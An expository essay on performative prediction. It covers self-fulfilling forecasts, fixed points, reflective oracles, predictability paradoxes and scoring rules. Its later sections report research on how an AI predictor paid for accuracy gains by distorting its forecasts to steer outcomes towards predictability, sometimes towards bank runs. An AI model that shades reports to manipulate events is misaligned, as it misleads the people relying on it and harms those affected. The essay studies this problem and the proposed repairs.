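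Stefan Banach's theorem of 1922 has a stricter condition, but it guarantees that exactly one self-consistent forecast exists and that repeated correction approaches it from any starting point. The condition is that changing the forecast by any amount changes the outcome by at most L times that amount, where L is a fixed number below 1. For a smooth curve, this means the slope is always between −L and L. The slope is 0.5 for the bank whose risk of failure was 0.06 + 0.5p. A forecaster who starts with the private estimate of 6% and keeps correcting would publish 9%, 10.5% and 11.25%, halving the distance to the self-consistent forecast of 12% each time.

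A slope below 1 in absolute value is sufficient for a single correct forecast, but not necessary. Smith's election has a slope of −1.5 around the crossing, and 50.8% is still the only correct forecast, because a curve that never rises can cross the diagonal only once, however steeply it falls. But repeatedly correcting the forecast in that election does not lead to 50.8%.

### A reaction that jumps

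Suppose the forecast is the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge this evening. If the forecaster publishes anything below 50%, drivers use the bridge as usual and the chance of a jam is 80%. At 50% or above, many of them go another way and the chance is 20%:

f(p) = 0.8 if p is below 0.5
f(p) = 0.2 if p is 0.5 or more

No published forecast can be correct if every number below 50% leads to an outcome of 80% and every other number leads to 20%. The forecaster's best choice is 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. Simon's argument doesn't apply because the curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

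Now suppose the drivers respond gradually as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. Between those two numbers:

f(p) = 0.8 − 6 × (p − 0.45)

At p = 0.5 this gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% is now correct.

The forecaster would still need to know the drivers very well. If they actually respond between 47% and 57%, publishing 50% produces a 62% chance of a jam, so a two-point mistake about the drivers becomes a 12-point error in the forecast. When the curve is very steep, a correct forecast is therefore guaranteed to exist, but a real forecaster could easily miss it.

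### Whether real publics react gradually

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A driver either crosses the bridge or doesn't, and a voter can't cast 0.6 of a vote.

However, f describes the combined result of many choices. If each driver has a personal cut-off, and the cut-offs are spread between 45% and 55%, the number of drivers who stay away rises in small steps, which are negligible when there are enough drivers. In an election where no two voters switch at the same forecast, at least one forecast can be published that will be wrong by at most one vote. Barrow is right that the theorem then no longer guarantees an exact answer, but a vote forecast doesn't need to be that exact.

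The forecaster's uncertainty can also smooth the curve. Suppose all the drivers share one sharp cut-off, and the forecaster knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. For the forecaster, the chance of a jam follows the same sloping line as before, and 50% is self-consistent. That forecast would be right on average over many such bridges, even though the chance on any particular bridge would be 80% or 20%.

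Barrow's objection is more serious when one decision determines the result. The jump returns if an official has standing orders to close the bridge at a forecast of 50%, or if a navigation app diverts everyone at the same cut-off. A single reader need not cause a jump if the choice is partly random. *Fixed points and free will* explains that if someone's choice probabilities vary continuously with the forecast they read, some forecast of those probabilities will be correct. The post adds that this result depends entirely on the assumption of continuity, and that a reader who always does the opposite of what the forecast says violates it.

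Other critics doubted that the mathematics settles anything about society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argued that what Simon had to prove was not really mathematical. The sociologist Richard Henshel, whose 1995 work is cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, thought that continuous reaction functions misrepresent social behaviour and that the theorem rarely applies. In economics, Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

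Morgenstern's claim that publication necessarily makes a forecast wrong still fails despite these objections, because one continuous example is enough to refute it. But the objections mean that we can't rely on the theorem for a forecast about a real public until somebody has studied how that public reacts. The reactions of a large, varied electorate seem likely to be close enough to continuous, but those of a government department with a fixed trigger are not.

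### A bank run with three correct forecasts

A continuous reaction can also produce too many correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run is:

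f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at each of those values. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once readers had seen it.

The three forecasts differ in what happens after a small mistake. A fixed point is stable if the size of the slope there is below 1, because each correction then removes part of a small error. If the size is above 1, each correction adds to the error and the point is unstable. *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity* (2009) applies this standard result to the financier George Soros's ideas about markets.

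| Self-consistent forecast | Slope of f at that point | Effect of repeated correction nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Moves towards 10% |
| 60% | 1.225 | Moves away from 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | Moves towards 90% |

Suppose the newspaper first publishes 50%, and each later edition publishes what the probability of a run became after the previous edition. The next forecasts are about 48%, 45% and 41%, and after ten corrections the forecast is 12%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, the forecast rises and reaches 88% after ten corrections. Any starting point below 60% eventually leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%. The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%. Machine-learning developers do something similar when they repeatedly retrain a model on data that its predictions have affected.

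The forecasts between these points are also nearly correct. Any forecast from 60% to 90% would be within 2.3 percentage points of the probability it produced, and no forecast would miss by more than about eight points. A client who checked the newspaper's record and tolerated errors of that size would have no reason to reject any forecast.

Palacio-Vera's model helps explain why some situations have one answer and others several. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors joining a run are trackers. People in the model revise their expectations after each mistake. If a significant share are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If nearly all are trackers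 and they fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible, because their belief produces the outcome. The forecaster's main difficulty is then being believed.

### How strong the influence is in practice

Two self-consistent forecasts can exist only if the forecast's influence is very strong. Between 10% and 90%, the bank's curve has to rise by as much as the forecast does, so its average slope over that range is exactly 1. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by only one point everywhere, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and it is close to the forecaster's private estimate. The quantity to measure is therefore the slope of f, which is how much the outcome changes when only the forecast changes.

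Election results can't directly show whether a published forecast influenced the vote. A candidate who leads in the polls and then wins may have benefited from the polls or may have been popular all along. A wrong forecast doesn't prove influence either. In their work on the reliability of presidential election forecasts, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood list other causes of error, including voters whom pollsters failed to reach, mistakes in weighting the answers, and changes over time in how closely polls track results.

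Even the direction of a forecast's influence is uncertain. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* explains how a poll could be self-fulfilling if people conform by shifting their preferences towards the leading candidate or the most popular policy. But *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, which covers a period when constituencies voted on different days, describes a continuing dispute over whether early leaders normally extend their lead or lose some of it. The answer may depend on the country and on whether later voters have seen polls or actual results.

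Experiments can separate the effect of a poll from the popularity it measures. In a survey experiment on a national sample of American citizens, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was substantially behind in the polls. Partisans who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive. This conference paper provides causal evidence for a bandwagon effect, but only in the support that partisans express in a survey when one candidate is far behind. It doesn't measure turnout, which a forecast might affect differently, for example if supporters of a safe leader stay at home. It also doesn't give the slope of f for an election, because a real forecast competes with campaign news, other forecasts and voters' own impressions.

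Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, publish a new forecast every few seconds. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that these prices can coordinate donors, journalists and officials as well as inform them. The preprint uses other researchers' Polymarket transaction data to compare three events in the 2024 US presidential campaign. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a bet on Trump rose by 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only two points above where it started. The price initially rose by almost the same amount after the July assassination attempt on Trump, and it stayed at the higher level. When Biden withdrew, the price fell by four points and then recovered half of the loss.

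Nechepurenko combines the persistence of a price move, the agreement among traders and the number of traders behind it into a "Signal Credibility Index". The index is about 0.68 for the assassination attempt, 0.15 for the debate and 0.22 for the withdrawal. Nechepurenko infers that only the first price move would have had much social force. But data on how concentrated the trading was were not available, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate level for all three events. More importantly, the index only predicts influence, and nobody measured what donors or voters did because of the price.

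None of these price movements shows how much effect a forecast had. During and after the debate, the market's probability that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to 33% and then to roughly 50%. Donors and party leaders may have reacted to those numbers, but they had also watched the debate. The market-implied chance of a June cut in US interest rates fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in one day in April 2024, after inflation came in higher than expected. The inflation figure was itself a reason for the central bank not to cut. Nechepurenko accepts that a price movement is not enough to show that a forecast had an effect, and cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated. That research also suggests that elites respond to such numbers much more than ordinary voters do.

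A slope above 1 is most likely in financial crises, but economists disagree about them too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on game theory, cites Maurice Obstfeld's work describing conditions under which a balance-of-payments crisis could be purely self-fulfilling, and Paul Krugman's view that the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for this than some researchers had claimed. The finding that most failing American banks had weak fundamentals also suggests a flatter curve than the one in the newspaper example. For elections, an effect large enough to allow more than one correct forecast would be surprising, but no evidence here measures the slope well enough to rule it out.

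### When accuracy is not enough

Publishing a correct forecast can make matters worse. For the bank whose risk of failing was 0.06 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast was 0.12, and publishing it doubled the risk from 0.06.

Oesterheld and colleagues still treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty, because a reader can't safely act on a forecast if the true probability may be far from the published one. They add that a client might want more than self-consistency, especially from a very capable AI system. Ideally, such a system would not reason about how to influence the world at all, or would at least choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. One precaution they mention is to use a predictor of this kind only where exactly one forecast is self-consistent and its consequences are desirable.

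In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards the main problem as having more than one correct answer. In one example, a founder asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and announcing either 10% or 90% would make that number correct. By choosing a number, the oracle makes a decision about her company that she did not ask it to make.

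The same is true of the newspaper. If it published 10% for each of 100 banks like the one in the example, about ten would suffer runs. If it published 90%, about 90 would. Its forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases, so readers could not tell from its record which number it should have published.

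## Why a predictor cannot always work out its own effects

To publish a correct forecast, a predictor has to know how people will respond to it. In the simplest case where this fails, a reader learns the prediction and does the opposite, so no correct forecast exists. But even when a correct forecast exists and the predictor knows every relevant fact, it sometimes can't work out how people will respond.

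### The contrary reader

Suppose a predictor must write down on Monday whether Ann will vote yes or no in Tuesday's referendum. Ann reads the prediction before voting and always votes the other way. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write the predictor's task as P = A, where P is the prediction and A is the act. Ann's habit makes A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which has no solution. Ann doesn't need a special kind of free will to do this, since a very simple computer program could do the same.

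A correct prediction can exist even when an act depends on the prediction. With two options, there are four possible rules for turning a prediction into an act, and only "do the opposite" leaves no correct prediction. With ten options, about 35% of all possible rules leave none. Rummens and Cuypers therefore seem too pessimistic in thinking that there will generally be no correct prediction in such cases.

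Ann may be able to defeat the predictor even if it keeps the prediction secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option is better. This person has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before choosing. If Ann is such a person and the information implies that she will vote yes, she works this out and votes no. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. People can also infer a prediction from what the predictor does. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record, so the driver takes more care.

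Scriven thought that such a person could falsify statistical predictions just as easily. If the predictor says Ann will choose from a certain half of her options r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time. Under this rule, though, a forecast of 50% comes true. To falsify every forecast, Ann's response has to jump at some value of r, as the drivers' did at the bridge.

Scriven also doubted that Simon's theorem about elections was relevant here. Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing how people would vote without a forecast and how they react to one, and the voters know neither. A single contrary voter rich enough to repeat the poll could work out a forecast of the exact count and foil it, but would change the count by only one vote.

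### Who can finish the calculation

If the prediction is secret, Ann has to reproduce the predictor's calculation, and the predictor has to allow for hers. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed without argument that Ann and the predictor could both finish their calculations.

Suppose Ann and the predictor each have to go through the other's whole calculation and then take at least one more step. If Ann can take a steps and the predictor can take p, Ann finishes only if a ≥ p + 1, and the predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1, so at most one of them can finish. If the predictor finishes, Ann has to vote without knowing the prediction, and the prediction is correct. If Ann finishes, the predictor has to guess.

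Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a reader it cannot predict. But Scriven wanted a single reader whom no possible predictor could predict, and Lewis and Richardson argue that such a reader would have to be capable of endless calculation.

Their reply works only when Ann has to work out the prediction herself. If the predictor must show her the slip on Monday, she has nothing to calculate, and more computing power doesn't help the predictor.

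### What the argument leaves standing

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor outside the system from one inside it. Nothing in the system can react to an outside predictor's answer, because that answer isn't an event in the system. An inside predictor's answer is a physical event, such as ink on a slip of paper, and can be among the causes of the act it predicts.

Suppose the inside predictor finds no consistent answer and writes "no" by default. Ann then votes yes. An outside predictor could foresee both the "no" and Ann's vote. The inside predictor could foresee them too, but writing "yes" on the slip would make Ann vote no.

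Ann's vote follows from what is written on the slip, which follows from the predictor's default, so the argument doesn't show that her vote is undetermined. Scriven accepted that exact laws might govern such choices and that someone could explain the choices afterwards, but denied that this makes them predictable. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects the further claim that the paradox leaves room for free will by making a deterministic universe unpredictable.

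A secret prediction can also still be correct under this argument. The predictor could show Ann a slip marked "no" and seal another marked "yes" in an envelope. The sealed prediction will be correct as long as she can't open the envelope or work out what it contains.

Being inside the system often makes no practical difference. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit. The physical work of calculating the orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but the astronomer can ignore that effect.

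### The diagonal proof

A proof from the theory of computation shows that every program that predicts agents must get some agent wrong. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply it to programs that predict whether an AI agent will behave dangerously, but the same steps work for other yes-or-no predictions about agents:

1. Suppose a program called Predict can read the code of any agent. It always finishes, and it prints either "withdraw" or "stay".
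2. Write an agent called Contrary that runs Predict on Contrary's own code. A standard result called the recursion theorem guarantees that someone can write a program with access to its own code.
3. If Predict prints "withdraw", Contrary stays. If Predict prints "stay", Contrary withdraws.
4. Either way, Predict is wrong about Contrary.

Adding a rule to Predict that gives the right answer for Contrary makes a new program, and the same steps produce a new agent that falsifies it. Like Lewis and Richardson's argument, the proof gives each predictor its own contrary agent and doesn't produce one agent that defeats them all.

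The conclusion no longer follows if Predict can sometimes print "don't know", or if it covers only agents that have less time than it does. If every agent must act within a million steps, a predictor can run each one for a million steps to see what it does, and none of those agents would have time to run the predictor first. But if the predictor publishes its answers, the agents can read them without running it, so the time limit no longer stops them from responding to its predictions.

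### The regress and its cost

Even if a correct forecast exists, the predictor may fail to find it. To predict what readers will do, it needs the text they will read. That text is its own forecast, which depends on its prediction of what they will do.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same problem in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs and each has the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running that code, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice.

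If the readers react only to the published number, the predictor can take each possible forecast in turn and work out what would happen if people read it. This avoids the regress because the predictor doesn't have to guess which forecast it will publish. It could find the bank's self-consistent forecast of 12% this way.

Checking every whole percentage takes 101 simulations of the readers. If the reaction is continuous, the predictor can find an answer to within one percentage point in about seven simulations, by repeatedly halving the range in which the curve must cross the diagonal. But if the predictor publishes answers to five questions together, and readers react to the whole set, there are 101^5 possible sets of whole percentages, or about 10.5 billion. Shortcuts exist for some reaction functions, but nobody knows one that works for all of them nearly as well as halving works for a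 single question.

The regress returns if someone tries to work out the forecast before the predictor publishes it, or if two predictors' answers each depend on the other's.

### Popper's and MacKay's versions

In 1950 Popper argued that no predictor can completely predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments concern how much a predictor can know about itself. It can't fully describe its own act of describing, and it can't hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. The other argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness results, which imply that a consistent and sufficiently rich mathematical system can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it could answer a later question about the consistency of its own information, and argued that it couldn't say in advance.

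Rummens and Cuypers object that a better computer could respond to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. The arguments about self-knowledge are harder to avoid if the predictor has to forecast everything it will do. But a predictor that tries each possible forecast in turn needs information about how readers would respond, which doesn't require a complete description of itself.

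The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person is not obliged to believe a prediction of their own choice before they make it. Suppose a scientist examines Ann's brain and predicts that she will vote yes. If Ann hears this and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist examined. The scientist may be able to find a prediction that would be correct if Ann believed it. But if she disbelieved it, it might be wrong, and she would not have made a mistake.

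Rummens and Cuypers reply that MacKay's view implausibly implies that no prediction of a human choice is true or false, because it allows a prediction to be true only if it would stay true whether or not the person choosing heard and believed it. MacKay was right that a forecast's correctness can depend on whether people believe it, as it did with the price of wheat, but there is still a fact about what the price will be.

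### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an "oracle" is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions by unspecified means. Fallenstein and colleagues define a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

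Let M be this program:

Suppose a machine M asks an oracle whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than 50%. M then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because M would always output 0, and one that always answered no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, so the oracle may answer at random. M can't reliably make the oracle wrong, because each query uses a new random draw that M can't compute in advance.

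Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other, provided every program always finishes and outputs 0 or 1. In Matching Pennies, two players who use the oracle to choose their best moves each play heads half the time. The proof uses a more general version of the fixed-point theorem that guarantees a self-consistent forecast.

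However, the oracle's consistency lasts only until it gives its answer. Someone who hears "yes" and knows how M works can be certain that M will output 0. The same would happen with the bridge where no published forecast could be correct. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each evening to decide whether to announce "a jam is likely" or "a jam is unlikely", and drivers react as they would to a high or low forecast. Over many evenings, jams happen 50% of the time, but they happen on only 20% of the evenings when the forecaster calls a jam likely and on 80% of the evenings when the forecaster calls one unlikely. Randomising makes the overall frequency consistent, but it doesn't give drivers a correct forecast for any particular evening.

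No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle for all programs, even if it makes random choices. A contrary agent could estimate how often the program would answer yes and then do the opposite of its more frequent answer. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that a reflective oracle can be "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce estimates that approach the oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell how close they are.

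The task is finite if the questions form a short list, refer only to one another and call the oracle a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn such a list into a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For ten questions that each call the oracle up to three times, the game has 70 players.

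Every participant also has to use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) makes this assumption so that players can reason consistently about each other's strategies. Real depositors don't share an oracle. Even if they did, several oracles might be possible, because every Nash equilibrium corresponds to one. Suppose two depositors each want to withdraw only if the other does. One reflective oracle would lead both to stay and another would lead both to withdraw, so the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't settle whether the bank suffers a run.

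### Probabilities for one's own choices

Choosing what to publish is a decision, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can give a probability to each option. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that they can't. A person's probability for an event is commonly measured by the price they would pay for a bet on it. Suppose Ann, who is still undecided, can pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if she votes yes. If she cares little about the referendum, she can buy the ticket, vote yes and gain 70p for certain. She would still gain if the ticket cost 90p. The price she will pay therefore reflects how much the bet changes her incentives and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to vote yes. Such a probability would also seem useless to her, since she can compare the options by their results.

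James Joyce replied that the betting argument relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek also argued that a person can predict their own choice while making it. They seem right about measurement. If Ann has voted yes in nine of the last ten referendums, that is evidence about how she will vote on Tuesday, even if offering her a bet would change her vote. Joyce added that beliefs about one's own decisions tend to make themselves true, as some forecasts do.

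Fallenstein and colleagues describe a test by Joyce and Allan Gibbard called self-ratification. An act passes if it is still the best choice after the person takes into account that they are choosing it. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, a player who wants to match and chooses heads should expect the opponent to have foreseen this and chosen tails. Heads fails the test because tails would then be the better choice. Tossing a coin passes.

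### The report as evidence or as an intervention

A predictor deciding between reports can treat each one as evidence or as an intervention. If it treats the report as evidence, the chance of failure given a report of 90% is normally:

P(failure and report of 90%) / P(report of 90%)

If the predictor is certain that it won't report 90%, this is zero divided by zero, so the formula can't be used to work out what would happen if it did. A predictor that treats the report as an intervention, do(report = 90%), needs only a model of how people would react. Heitzig recommends this approach for an oracle that models its own report as the result of earlier causes, such as its own parameters.

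The two approaches can give different answers even when both are defined. Suppose again that 20 of 100 banks hold bad loans. Without a public warning, 40% of the bad banks fail and none of the sound ones do. A warning adds 10 percentage points to any bank's risk of failure. The predictor usually reads the accounts and then warns about 15 of the bad banks and 5 of the sound ones. Before reading a particular bank's accounts, it considers how a warning would affect that bank's risk.

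| How the predictor treats its report | Failure rate with a warning | Failure rate without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 40% | 2.5% | 37.5 points |
| As an intervention | 18% | 8% | 10 points |

The first row compares the banks that usually receive a warning with those that don't. The second compares warning all 100 banks with warning none. If the predictor used the first row to decide whether warnings do too much harm, it would overestimate their effect almost fourfold. But a depositor who sees only the warning should treat it as evidence, because 40% of the banks that receive one fail.

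Once the predictor knows from the accounts that a bank has bad loans, both approaches give a 50% risk with a warning and 40% without one. They agree because the predictor now knows about the loans, which influenced both its report and the bank's chance of failing. A machine-learning system may lack information about some of the things that influence its own reports, so the two approaches may disagree.

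The intervention figures also hold only if depositors respond as they always have. If the predictor started warning about banks at random, at first 18% of the banks it warned about would fail, instead of 40%. Depositors who noticed would presumably take the warnings less seriously, and a warning would then add less than 10 points to a bank's risk.

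## What a forecaster paid for accuracy will report

Even a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react to each number may not publish the self-consistent one. Once the report affects the event, the forecaster can improve a proper score either by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict.

### The Brier score when the report moves the event

Suppose a weak bank's risk of failing is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, so that every 10 points added to the published forecast add 2.5 points to the risk. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, because 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6. As before, the expected Brier penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q is:

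(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Reporting 60% makes the first term zero and the second 0.6 × 0.4, for an expected penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster reports 65% instead, the risk rises to 61.25% and the expected penalty falls to 0.23875, even though the forecast is now wrong by nearly four points.

No other report scores better than 65% here. If f is a straight line with a slope s below 0.5, and c is the self-consistent forecast, the best report is:

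0.5 + (c − 0.5) × (1 − s) / (1 − 2s)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1, respectively. With a slope of 0.25, the fraction is 1.5, so the forecaster reports a probability 15 points from 50% instead of 10.

The fraction grows without limit as the slope approaches 0.5. If depositors react more strongly, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is still 60%, but the expected penalty for reporting p is now 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls until p reaches 1. The forecaster does best by announcing that the bank is certain to fail, which makes the true risk 80% and the expected penalty 0.20. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) derives an equivalent formula, in which the best report goes to an extreme once the slope reaches one half.

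| Reaction function | Report | True probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 60% (self-consistent) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.45 + 0.25p | 65% (best score) | 61.25% | 0.23875 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% (self-consistent) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 100% (best score) | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.06 + 0.5p | 12% (self-consistent) | 12% | 0.106 |
| 0.06 + 0.5p | 0% (best score) | 6% | 0.06 |
| 0.75 − 0.25p | 60% (self-consistent) | 60% | 0.24 |
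| 0.75 − 0.25p | 58.3% (best score) | 60.4% | 0.2396 |

The cause is the second term of the penalty, q(1 − q), which applies even to a perfectly accurate forecaster. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The first term is at its minimum at the self-consistent forecast, so a small misreport adds very little to it. At the first bank, moving the report from 60% to 61% adds about 0.00006 to the first term and subtracts 0.0005 from the second.

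The misreport can help or harm the people who rely on the forecast. A forecaster paid by the Brier score would falsely call the third bank in the table, the one from the beginning, perfectly safe, but this keeps the risk at 6% instead of the 12% an honest forecast would produce. At the second bank, the same method of payment raises the risk from 60% to 80%. The last row shows a self-defeating forecast, where the forecaster understates the risk because a lower number makes failure more likely and so easier to predict. The newspaper's bank-run forecast could correctly be 10%, 60% or 90%, but the best-scoring report is 100%, which leads to a run with a probability of about 95%.

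### How large the error can be

Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, some reaction function makes a different report score better. This can happen even if the reaction is so weak that only one forecast is self-consistent.

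They also show that such cases are the norm. If someone draws a smooth reaction function at random, from a distribution that doesn't favour any exact value or slope, the probability that the best-scoring report is self-consistent is zero, apart from reports of 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, a report between those extremes can be both best-scoring and self-consistent only if the reaction function is flat at that report or the report is exactly 50%.

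These results don't say how wrong the report will be. For that, Oesterheld and colleagues give an upper limit:

Error ≤ (influence × gain from predictability) / strictness

The error is the distance between the report and the true probability after people have read the report. Influence is the slope of f. The gain from predictability is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score improves as the event becomes easier to predict. Strictness is how sharply the scoring rule curves around the honest report, and so how quickly the penalty for a misreport grows.

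For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the limit on the error is the slope s times the report's distance from 50%. At the first bank this is 0.25 × 0.15, or 3.75 percentage points, which equals the error in the example. The error is always at most half the slope. If the slope is below 1, dividing the limit by 1 − s gives a limit on how far the report can be from the self-consistent forecast. Here that second limit is five percentage points.

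The distortion is therefore small when the forecast has little influence. With a slope of 0.1 and a self-consistent forecast of 60%, the best report is 61.25%, which is wrong by about one point. The distortion is worse for confident forecasts. If the self-consistent forecast is 90%, the best report is 95%, and the true probability is 90.5%. A reader who sees 95% would think the event has a 5% chance of not happening, about half the true 9.5%.

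Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions and calculated the report with the best expected Brier score for each. They stopped 52 calculations that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. The distance is 0.10 if, for example, one outcome's probability is seven points too high and another's is seven points too low. The reports were further from the self-consistent forecast, by 0.15 on average.

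The limit based on influence alone was very loose in these simulations, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. The position of the self-consistent forecast was a better guide to the error than the strength of the influence. Errors of several points were common in the simulations when influence was substantial. We can't infer how common they are among real forecasters, because the simulations used random functions rather than estimates of how any public reacts.

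### Designing a better scoring rule

The limit suggests choosing a scoring rule that is very strict compared with the gain from predictability. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a rule can make the error as small as the client likes, provided the client knows an upper bound on the slope of f. Under this rule, the strictness and the gain both grow in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the reported probability. The gain divided by the strictness is then always 1/K, so the error is at most the slope divided by K.

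The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.5, K has to be 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A human forecaster would have little reason to work on the questions with small penalties, and an AI model trained this way might be much worse at them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this drawback.

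If several forecasts are self-consistent, the forecaster still prefers some to others under the repaired rule. The best-scoring one is always either the highest or the lowest. The newspaper would therefore get a nearly accurate forecast, but the forecaster would have a financial interest in whether the bank suffers a run.

The repair fails with three or more outcomes. Some error remains possible under any proper rule, and when the forecast's influence is weak, this unavoidable error is roughly proportional to that influence. A forecast over two outcomes can only move up or down a line, so the rule has to be strict only along that line. With three outcomes, raising the forecast for one may shift the true chances of the other two, so the rule has to be strict in every direction compared with the gain from predictability. No rule is that strict over the whole range of possible forecasts.

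### Audits

A client could instead punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the score, and a forecaster caught misreporting pays a fine. The further the report is from the forecaster's private estimate, the more likely the audit is to catch it. In the paper's main model, the true probability moves from the private estimate towards the published number, so the private estimate is also the self-consistent forecast. The first two banks in the table fit this model with a private estimate of 60%.

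Suppose the chance of being caught is the square of the misreport, so a forecaster who is 10 points off has a 1% chance of paying. A fine of 1 is as large as the worst possible Brier penalty. Chan's formula then gives these best reports:

| Slope of f | No audit | Fine of 1 | Fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% | 60.5% |

Audits help a great deal, but no fine brings the report all the way to 60%. A tiny misreport brings only a tiny expected fine and a tiny loss of accuracy, and the gain from making the event more predictable is larger than both. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, unless the private estimate is 0%, 50% or 100%.

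The only fully successful rule in Chan's paper drops the payment for accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed salary and faces the audit, so it can do better only by avoiding misreporting. This assumes an auditor can find out what the forecaster privately believes. A court might obtain a financial institution's internal documents, but Chan doubts that anyone could impose a comparable penalty on an algorithm.

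The audit can also reward a forecast that is honest but inaccurate. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts push the true probability back towards 50%, for example because a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Chan counts a forecaster as honest for reporting the private estimate. If that estimate is 90% and the forecaster publishes it, the true probability falls to about 64%. The fixed salary and audit would reward this forecast, which is off by 26 points.

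### Choosing the best report and retraining on the last one

So far, the forecaster has chosen a report by working out how each possible report would affect the event. Developers of many real systems instead retrain them on whatever happened after the last forecast, which is the repeated correction described earlier.

At the first bank, repeated retraining would make the forecast settle at 60%, wherever it started. Each round fits the forecast to the latest failure rate as if that rate were fixed, so training doesn't reward the model for pushing the rate towards an extreme.

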